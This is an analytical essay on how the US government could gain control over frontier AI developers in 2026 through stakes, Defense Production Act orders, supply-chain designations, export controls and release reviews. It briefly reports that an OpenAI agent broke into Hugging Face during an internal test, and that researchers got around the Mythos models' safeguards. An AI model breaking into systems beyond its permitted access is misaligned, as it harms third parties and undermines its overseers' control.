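On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. According to Mint's summary of the report, Altman and his colleagues suggested that other large American AI companies also contribute 5% each. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a pool of investments the government holds for its citizens. Their model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays part of the returns to Alaska's residents. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan would probably need approval from Congress.

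Anthropic's position is harder to establish. One unnamed source told Reuters that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) later described this as a denial by both sides, which is a stronger claim than Reuters reported.

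In a White House interview on September 28, Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalize the frontier laboratories (TIME, 2026). Asked why the government had not taken shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He boasted of a gain of about $60 billion on Intel, but a sharp fall in the share price had cut the value of the whole holding to about $41 billion by late October. He also warned that regulation could put companies out of business. His "no" is some evidence against a takeover, but Henry Paulson's assurances in 2008 are a reason not to give it much weight.

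Fundraising since then has brought in other investors. OpenAI closed the first part of a new round in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had sought. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists a group from the United Arab Emirates among the investors, but not the US government. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately, all to technology companies, alongside its stock market listing. xAI has merged with SpaceX, which went public in June, so taking a stake in xAI would now probably mean taking one in SpaceX's rocket business too.

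| Company and date | Valuation | Value of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion |
| OpenAI, valuation first sought for the autumn round | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion |
| Anthropic, November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI, June 2026, at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | $88.5 billion |

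A 5% government stake in OpenAI would have risen in value by about $20 billion between March and November, but the government's voting power would not have increased. Unless the contract added special rights, the government could not have blocked a training run or a release, whatever the stake was worth.

The public benefit is also smaller than it looks. The 5% stake in OpenAI would provide a one-time gain of about $180 per American, and only if the fund sold its shares. Dividends are unlikely soon, because the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

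### A first step or a substitute

Kalash's claim that nationalization begins with measures such as equity stakes has some merit. Owning part of a company gives officials a reason to follow its business and a legal relationship that they can later renegotiate. According to Intel's filing, the Commerce Department may amend their agreement on its own to comply with future changes in federal law. A later Congress could therefore change the terms of a passive stake without buying anything.

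The history of rescues supports this view less than it seems to. The government's leverage over General Motors came first from its loans, and it received shares later. The stake didn't outlast the crisis, because the government sold the shares, losing roughly $10 billion on an investment of nearly $50 billion.

The opposing view is that a stake replaces control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would have a financial incentive to help AI companies grow. Officials with that much at risk might hesitate to block a profitable release. Techdirt offers a harsher version, in which Trump demands a cut in return for leaving the companies alone, and a company keeps its freedom for as long as he is satisfied. Such a deal gives him influence, but far less than final authority over training,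 weights and release.

For now the second view fits the evidence better. OpenAI itself offered the stake, the amounts under discussion are small, and Trump talks about stakes almost entirely in terms of money. In May he told Fortune that he "should have asked for more" of Intel and that the government could sell its shares slowly (Malay Mail, 2026). Sanders is the exception, because he wants government ownership for the sake of control.

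If the government does take a stake in a frontier developer, its terms should settle most of the argument:

| Term | Suggests a step toward control | Suggests revenue-sharing or patronage |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Government votes as it likes | No votes, or votes with the board |
| Vetoes | Cover training, weights or release | None |
| Information | Training plans, unreleased models | The same reports as other shareholders |
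| Warrants and conversion | Triggered if the company refuses a government request | None, or tied to financial events |
| Holder | President, Pentagon or another security agency | Independent fund that must earn returns |
| Sale | Barred, or only to a buyer the government picks | Gradual sale on the open market |

Vetoes deserve the most weight, followed by the conditions that trigger warrants. A warrant that let the government buy a majority stake if a company refused military work would be close to a threat of nationalization, even if the initial stake were 1%. Voting exceptions also need careful reading. The exception in the Intel deal, for harm to the company's relationship with the government, would cover more at an AI company whose products the government also tests and buys. But it would apply only to shareholder votes, and decisions about training runs normally don't go to one.

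An Intel-style stake in OpenAI should barely change the estimated probability of full state control, and might lower it slightly. A golden share that gave the government a veto over model releases should raise that probability noticeably, whatever the share cost.

### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and its selling shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. OpenAI has delayed its own offering, which CNBC's sources expect in 2027.

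A stock market listing makes a company more expensive to buy. Half of Anthropic would have cost about $750 billion at the offer price, counting employees' options and similar rights. A listing also means that many more people would lose money if the government seized the company, especially once index funds hold the shares, and it gives them a market price to cite when they claim compensation.

Buying half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give a government control of the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes two special shares. The seven co-founders jointly hold one, which carries 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, holds the other, which elects four of the seven directors. If the ordinary shares carry all the remaining votes,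 half of them would carry about a quarter of the total. Sanders's 50% tax would not bring control either, unless his law overrode the charter. A government that wanted control would do better to seek a say in choosing the trustees, and that would be a much stronger sign than buying 5%.

A stock market listing does little to stop a government from taking control of a company without buying it. The railroads, AT&T and Fannie Mae all had outside shareholders when the US government took charge of them.

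Anthropic's new money makes one path to government control less likely, at least for a while, because the company has little need of a rescue that might come with conditions. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering then brought in about $79 billion more. Of its commitments, $69.8 billion fall due within 12 months. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. But Anthropic's total commitments come to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. If revenue fell well short of them, it could need the kind of help that preceded the government's majority stake in GM.

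A stock market listing helps outside observers most by requiring disclosure. Listed American companies must promptly report major agreements to the securities regulator, and Intel's report, which included the voting rules and warrant terms, was ready three days after it signed. Anthropic now has the same duty, but OpenAI, the one of the two that has discussed a government stake, does not, so it could give the government 5% without publishing the most important terms.

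## How to read the Defense Production Act and other legal compulsion

The US government can compel a company to act without owning any of it, mainly through the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Orders under the act are common in other parts of the economy, though one to an AI company would make headlines. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of purchases a year, most of them routine. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes the law as a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties have used to subsidize industries they favor. Observers can therefore learn little from a president's use of the act until they know which power he used and what he demanded.

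The act does not let the president seize a company. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the original version had seven authorities, including one to requisition property. Congress renewed only three in 1953 and let the requisition power expire.

### What each part of the act can require

| Power | What it could require of an AI developer | What it could require of a chip supplier or data center | Strength as a sign |
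|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Serve the military before other customers | Deliver to the government first | Weak if routine, moderate if the order overrides usage limits |
| Allocation (Title I) | Reserve computing for government work | Ship only to certain buyers or for certain uses | Strong |
| Funding (Title III) | Nothing, unless it accepts the money | Nothing, unless it accepts the money | Weak |
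| Information gathering (Title VII) | Report training runs, tests and security | Report customers and capacity | Weak |
| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Nothing, but it may coordinate with rivals | Nothing, but it may coordinate with rivals | Weak |

Under Title I, the president can require that a contract he considers necessary for national defense take priority over all others. Anyone he finds capable of doing the work must accept the contract. Willfully refusing is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which would worry a trillion-dollar company far more than the fine. The statute exempts employment contracts, so the president could make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its other customers, but he couldn't make its researchers stay in their jobs.

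Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce Department regulations describe three ways to do this. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for government orders, a directive orders it to take or stop an action, and an allotment caps how much of something may go to a specific use. Officials could use a set-aside to reserve part of Nvidia's output, or an allotment to limit the chips available for commercial training runs.

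The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The statute requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents them as a condition on Title I in general. The president could therefore send Anthropic a single priority order without these findings, but he would need them to ration AI chips. If officials started to describe chips as scarce, critical and essential to national defense, they might be preparing to ration them.

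Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies that expand production. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA work in fiscal year 2027, and the largest items that the Congressional Research Service mentions are for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, although the president can waive this in an emergency. Since $50 million is a small sum in frontier AI, a large subsidy would probably leave a public record. A subsidy alone would be weak evidence of a move toward control, because subsidies to vital industries have usually not led to it. The clause that lets the government install its own equipment in private plants matters more, because the government could later withdraw or redirect any chips it owned in a company's data center.

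Title VII lets the government demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. It also protects competitors from antitrust liability when they cooperate under an approved voluntary agreement. In June 2026 Trump invoked this provision for munitions makers, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. An official said he wanted the companies' collective advice on supply problems.

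A similar agreement among frontier developers might cover protecting model weights or sharing computing. It would be a weak sign of government control, because the companies would still make their own decisions. It would be a stronger sign if officials declared that the agreement had failed, as they did with the railroads shortly before the 1917 takeover.

### Whether the temporary powers are in force

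The act's temporary powers are in force through December 11, 2026. They include Title III funding, the power to demand information and both Title I powers. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress later extended them to September 30, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap spending law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the authorities it extended.

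The Defense Production Act powers expire after December 11 unless Congress extends them again. Congress still faced that deadline in mid-November, when Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported on the defense spending bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a further stopgap into January or March 2027 among the likely outcomes. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, so it will probably renew it again, perhaps after a short gap.

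Parts of the DPA would remain in force after a lapse. Agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, but they could arguably keep placing orders under rated contracts already awarded, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The provision on voluntary agreements is permanent, as is the one that shields companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply with a DPA order. A lapse would also reveal little about the government's intentions toward AI, since the 2025 lapse coincided with a general government shutdown.

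### Three uses on AI, from weakest to strongest

The weakest use was the reporting requirement of 2023. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October, using the DPA's power to collect information. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results, who held the weights and how they protected them. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

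The requirement left companies free to train, store and release their models as they liked. Officials learned from it which companies were training large models and where the computers were. A government would need this information before a takeover but also needs it for ordinary regulation, so a revived requirement would be weak evidence that a takeover is coming. The president could revive it quickly, because doing so would require no new law while the temporary powers last.

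Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 was a stronger sign because he was trying to change what a company supplied. He proposed using the DPA to obtain Anthropic's model without the company's limits on its use, but he never issued the order. Officials who threaten a company may be bargaining, and a threat they drop when the company refuses is much weaker evidence than an order they defend in court.

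No president has yet used the DPA to allocate AI chips or computing capacity. Doing so would be the strongest of the three because it would affect every developer at once, including those that had never had a dispute with the government. It would also affect the first decision right, since a company without chips can't start a training run.

In a war, the government might use its allocation powers to divert chip production to missiles and radar, with no plan to control AI. The estimated probability of full state control should therefore rise only a little if the chips went to weapons makers. It should rise a lot if they went to a federal training program while companies waited, since continued allocation could eventually give the state a monopoly on frontier computing.

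### Whether an order can remove a company's limits

Hegseth's threat raised a legal question that no court has answered for an AI model. The government could ask an AI company for three things under Title I, each with a weaker legal case than the one before.

The first is faster or larger delivery of a model that the company already sells, on its usual terms. The act clearly allows this.

The second possible demand is for the same model without the contract's usage limits. Government lawyers could point out that the act requires any capable company to accept a contract that the president deems necessary, and Anthropic is plainly capable of supplying Claude. The company could reply that the act lets the government put its orders first but doesn't let it write the terms of sale. Commerce Department regulations help the company, because they let a supplier reject a priority order when the buyer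 won't meet the supplier's regular terms. But they also let the department order the supplier to accept anyway, and the department could change the regulations.

The third is a new version of the model, retrained so that it no longer refuses certain tasks. The regulations also let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply. The best precedent for the government is from March 2020, when Trump ordered General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. GM was already preparing to make them with another company and had little reason to object, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a company resisted.

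In practice the second and third demands overlap. Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into Claude through training, so deleting a clause from the contract would not remove all of them. Someone would have to train a different model for the military.

The weak legal basis for a retraining order makes it more informative. A president who only wanted good terms would probably not risk losing in court over one. If he issued the order and the company complied, the state would have shown that it could order training as well as forbid it. The order would still cover only one product at one company, which is far short of full state control.

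### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho for the Congressional Research Service, reports that Anthropic's models were in use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company said today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better models might remove. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that would remain even if the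 models improved.

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On February 27 Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security and that no military contractor or supplier could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

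The Pentagon relied on two different laws for the designation, and Anthropic filed a lawsuit against each on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, March 26 | Left it in force, April |
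| Main ruling | Struck it down, August 27 | Upheld it 2–1, September 25 |

The San Francisco judge found that the first law covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Her ruling permanently blocked Hegseth's instruction that other military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

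The D.C. Circuit considered a law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude, within the meaning of the law, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The court did not require a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

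The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. It can't forbid them to deal with Anthropic in their other work, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### What punishing a supplier shows

The Pentagon chose to give up Anthropic's products, whereas a takeover would have given it the use of them. By May 1 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Excluding Anthropic made a takeover of the company look less likely in the near term and left it with the right to make its own decisions.

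The episode shows that the administration would not accept a supplier's veto over military use. The administration made this clear within days, relying on laws that Congress had written mainly to deal with hostile or compromised suppliers. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had published a coherent strategy for negotiating rights in AI systems and then undermined it with threats and punishment.

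The San Francisco judge pointed to a contradiction in the government's case. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the DPA, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. He then called the company a threat to it. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Later, the government discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. On this evidence, the designation was mostly a way to get better terms, not a first step toward seizure or proof that the government had lost interest in the company's models.

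The exclusion put little financial pressure on Anthropic. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or 1.4% of the $14 billion in yearly revenue the company was on course to earn in February. By May, it was on course to earn more than $47 billion a year. The day after the designation, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

Hegseth's instruction to other contractors could have done far more damage. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which also work for the military. If the courts had let him forbid them "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, the company might have lost the computers it needs to train models. A government that can cut off a developer's computing can also set conditions for restoring it. If the government tried such a boycott again with a law behind it, that would be a much stronger sign of state control than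 another canceled contract.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes it easier for the government to use exclusion again. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies may now be able to treat a domestic supplier's usage limits as a supply-chain risk whenever they conflict with government needs. Other developers will know this when they negotiate. If they all accept "any lawful use" terms, the government will gain considerable say over how the military uses AI, but no control over training, weights or release to anyone else. That would also remove one motive for a takeover, because no company would be refusing anything.

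### The steel mills and the limits of presidential power

A president who seized a laboratory without authorization from Congress, going beyond the DPA, would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No law authorized the seizure, but Truman argued that his constitutional powers were enough. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3.

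Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts still use. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. His power is then at its greatest. A priority order for a model that a company already sells would belong here while Title I is in force.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on events. An emergency order to pause a dangerous training run might fall here if no law addressed the subject.
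3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest. Jackson placed the steel seizure here because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes.

Seizing a frontier developer would probably also belong in the third category. Congress has given the president detailed powers over defense production but let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. Government lawyers would answer that letting a power expire isn't the same as forbidding it, which would move the case into the second category.

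Officials might also cite an older seizure law that is still in force. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place compulsory orders for military goods and take possession of a plant whose operator refuses to fill them. It applies to "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. A court might well decide that a general-purpose AI model is neither an article nor exclusively military, though a custom military version would come closer to qualifying. An order to a frontier developer under this law would be a stronger sign than an ordinary DPA order because a refusal could lead directly to seizure.

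The speed of the courts matters too. Truman held the steel mills for only 55 days, too short to meet the 90-day test for full state control. In the Anthropic case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's measures while it considered them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict". They ruled in September, after the 180 days allowed for removing Claude had run out. Judges might treat the seizure of a whole company less leniently than a purchasing decision. If they didn't, the government could hold a laboratory for more than 90 days even if it eventually lost the case.

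### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at market value. The clause rarely stops a takeover, because owners normally get compensation by suing afterwards. It also applies to temporary seizures. Roosevelt seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine, among others, in 1943, and in 1951 the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the company for losses during federal operation.

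Buying all of Anthropic at its opening price would cost about $2 trillion, but the government could gain control for much less. It could take charge of the company temporarily, as Wilson did with the railroads, and pay for the use of the business. Under Wilson's formula, which was based on average past operating income, a company with losses like OpenAI's would receive little or nothing, so its shareholders would surely ask a court for a different measure. The government could also demand a copy of the weights. The company would keep its copy but lose exclusive control of the weights. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so this too could require compensation, though nobody knows how a court would price it.

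Allocating chips would cost the government even less. During the First World War, it requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer named Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract. By that reasoning, a frontier developer whose chip order was diverted to the government would probably have no claim to compensation, even if it had to abandon a training run.

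Emergency legislation could remove some of these limits. A law authorizing the president to take possession of AI laboratories would move a seizure from Jackson's third category to his first, removing the main objection in *Youngstown*. Congress could also settle the doubts about Title I by stating that orders may override usage limits or require retraining. It can decide how owners claim compensation and let the government take control before paying. But it can't abolish compensation or the rights that the San Francisco judge enforced, since both come from the Constitution.

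H.R. 7688, the bill furthest along in Congress in 2026, would instead allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. A president can easily declare a national emergency, so the requirement would not be much of an obstacle, but it would give observers one more public step to watch for.

Congress will have to pass legislation on the DPA by the December deadline if the temporary powers are to continue. A plain extension should not change the estimated probability of full state control. Language that revived the requisition power, or let the president "take possession of" or "operate" computing facilities, should raise it sharply. When Congress passed such laws during past crises, the government took control within about five weeks.

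## How to read government control over model releases

A government can decide which AI models reach the public even if it owns no part of the company that makes them. In 2026, the US government went further in controlling releases than in taking shares or ordering production. In June, a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to switch off two models that customers were already using.

Control over releases is a separate sign because it only lets a government block a model, while full state control also requires the power to give companies orders. In practice, however, officials can demand other things in return for approving a release, because a company loses money every day it can't sell its best model. Those demands are better evidence of the officials' aims than the refusal itself.

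### Six degrees of control

| Degree | What the government can do | US example in 2026 | Strength as a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Test models that a company chooses to submit | Agreements with the Commerce Department's testing center | Very weak |
| Early access | Examine a model before other outsiders get it | Executive order of June 2 | Weak |
| Expected consultation | Count on companies to ask first, though no law requires it | OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for officials | Weak |
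| Power to delay | Hold a release back for a time | GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8 | Moderate |
| Power to forbid | Keep a model off the market or remove it | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Moderate |
| Power over internal training and use | Stop a company from training a model or using it in-house | Proposals only, apart from a side effect of the export controls | Strong |

The last degree, a ban on training or internal use, matters most because it affects the first decision right, the right to decide which models exist. A ban on release still lets a developer use a model for its own research without selling it.

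The government has moved both up and down this scale. In the spring, before any formal order existed, the White House refused to let Anthropic give its Mythos model to more companies. The AI commentator Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had legal authority for this, but Anthropic complied. The June order was much milder than that refusal, and the export controls ten days later were much harsher. Observers should therefore track the strongest power that officials have used, because the latest announcement may understate it.

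### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

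The government therefore sees the model before anyone else outside the company and helps decide who gets access next. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that a leaked draft had allowed 90 days, and attributes the cut to a compromise with officials who worried about slowing the industry.

The order disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This concedes less than it appears to, because Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order cites none. The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short.

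Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. If agencies began to use unreleased models in their own operations while the public waited, that would be a stronger sign of government control than early access for testing.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

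Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

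The letter relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

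Mayer Brown identifies several weak points in the legal argument:

- The department treated the model itself as a controlled technology. An earlier rule, from January 2025, had covered only model weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software, and a bill now in Congress would grant the power that the letter assumed.
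- It imposed a worldwide restriction under a regulation tied to particular countries.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from ordinary judicial review, so this was one of the few arguments open to a plaintiff. The government later withdrew the controls, which probably left the court with little to decide, and the department could claim the same authority again.

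Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 he exempted certain trusted partners of Anthropic, and the company's foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported, based on a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

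An ordinary regulator would ask for a promise to find and fix security problems. "Alignment" with US interests is a broader demand that could mean almost anything, including how a model answers political questions or which customers it serves. But there is no public evidence that the government demanded the weights, chose a training run or redirected research, so it appears to have acted as a regulator, though a harsh and hasty one.

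The letter went further by requiring Anthropic's foreign researchers, for two weeks, to have a federal license to use their own employer's models. The June 26 exemption lifted that requirement only for Mythos 5. The requirement seems to have been a side effect of export law, which counts showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An order written to decide which researchers may work on a model would be a much stronger sign that the government is taking control of development.

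Accounts of the hours before the letter differ. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model whose safeguards had failed, and was under export controls within two hours. Dean Ball, who helped the Trump administration develop its AI policy, is less sure what the government asked for. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he compares the episode to a company skipping an optional safety review in a country with no drug regulator. Some patients have bad reactions, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without saying whether it wants a remedy or an apology. If Ball is right, the letter shows how the administration behaves when it is surprised and angry, but is little evidence of a plan to control the industry.

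### Voluntary cooperation after June

Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic began, OpenAI was planning an open launch of GPT-5.6. On June 26 it instead released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying it did so at the government's request. No law required OpenAI to wait for the administration to approve a broad launch, which Axios reported on July 8 that it had done.

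In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps together created a licensing system in all but name. The order set up a review, the export controls showed what could happen to a company that resisted, and OpenAI then held back a model when asked. Conner's October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), added that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

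Conner is right about the incentives, though one punishment and one delay may not amount to a "system". Anthropic has kept releasing new models since the summer. That could mean officials are content with what they see, or that companies don't submit anything they expect officials to reject, and outsiders can't tell which. In the record of who holds each right, the entry for release at Anthropic changed in June from "company decides" to "state can forbid". "State can forbid" is also a reasonable entry for OpenAI, although nobody knows what would have happened if the company had refused.

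The White House accord of September 29 gives the government less control than the June order does. Six AI companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single voluntary page, which suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. The companies choose their own auditors and need nobody's permission to release a model. The accord is slight evidence that Trump would rather leave safety to the companies.

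Three weeks later, Michael said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The Information first reported the interview in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. As a vice chair of Trump's new AI task force, Michael manages the government's relations with the developers, so his words carry more weight than most officials'. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also mentioned Justice Department enforcement among the other tools available.

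The purpose Michael described matters more than the threat. The stated purpose of the June letter was at least to keep a dangerous capability away from foreign spies. But a company can fail to "cooperate" in ways that have nothing to do with danger, such as refusing a military contract. If officials blocked a release to win an unrelated dispute, they would be using their power over releases to make a company follow orders on other matters. That should greatly raise the estimated probability of full state control. Michael's statement should raise it only slightly, because so far it is just an interview answer.

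### What Congress might authorize

Two bills introduced in the House in 2026 would give parts of this control a legal basis. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the status of both as of November 26.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. They would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other agencies. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress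 ends on January 3. Otherwise he would have to introduce it again, though by then he will be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. In May Anthropic was on course to earn about $129 million a day, so a large developer could pay the fine for a while. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. It might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it, when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. As written, the bill would let the government issue prohibitions but give it little power over what happens inside a developer.

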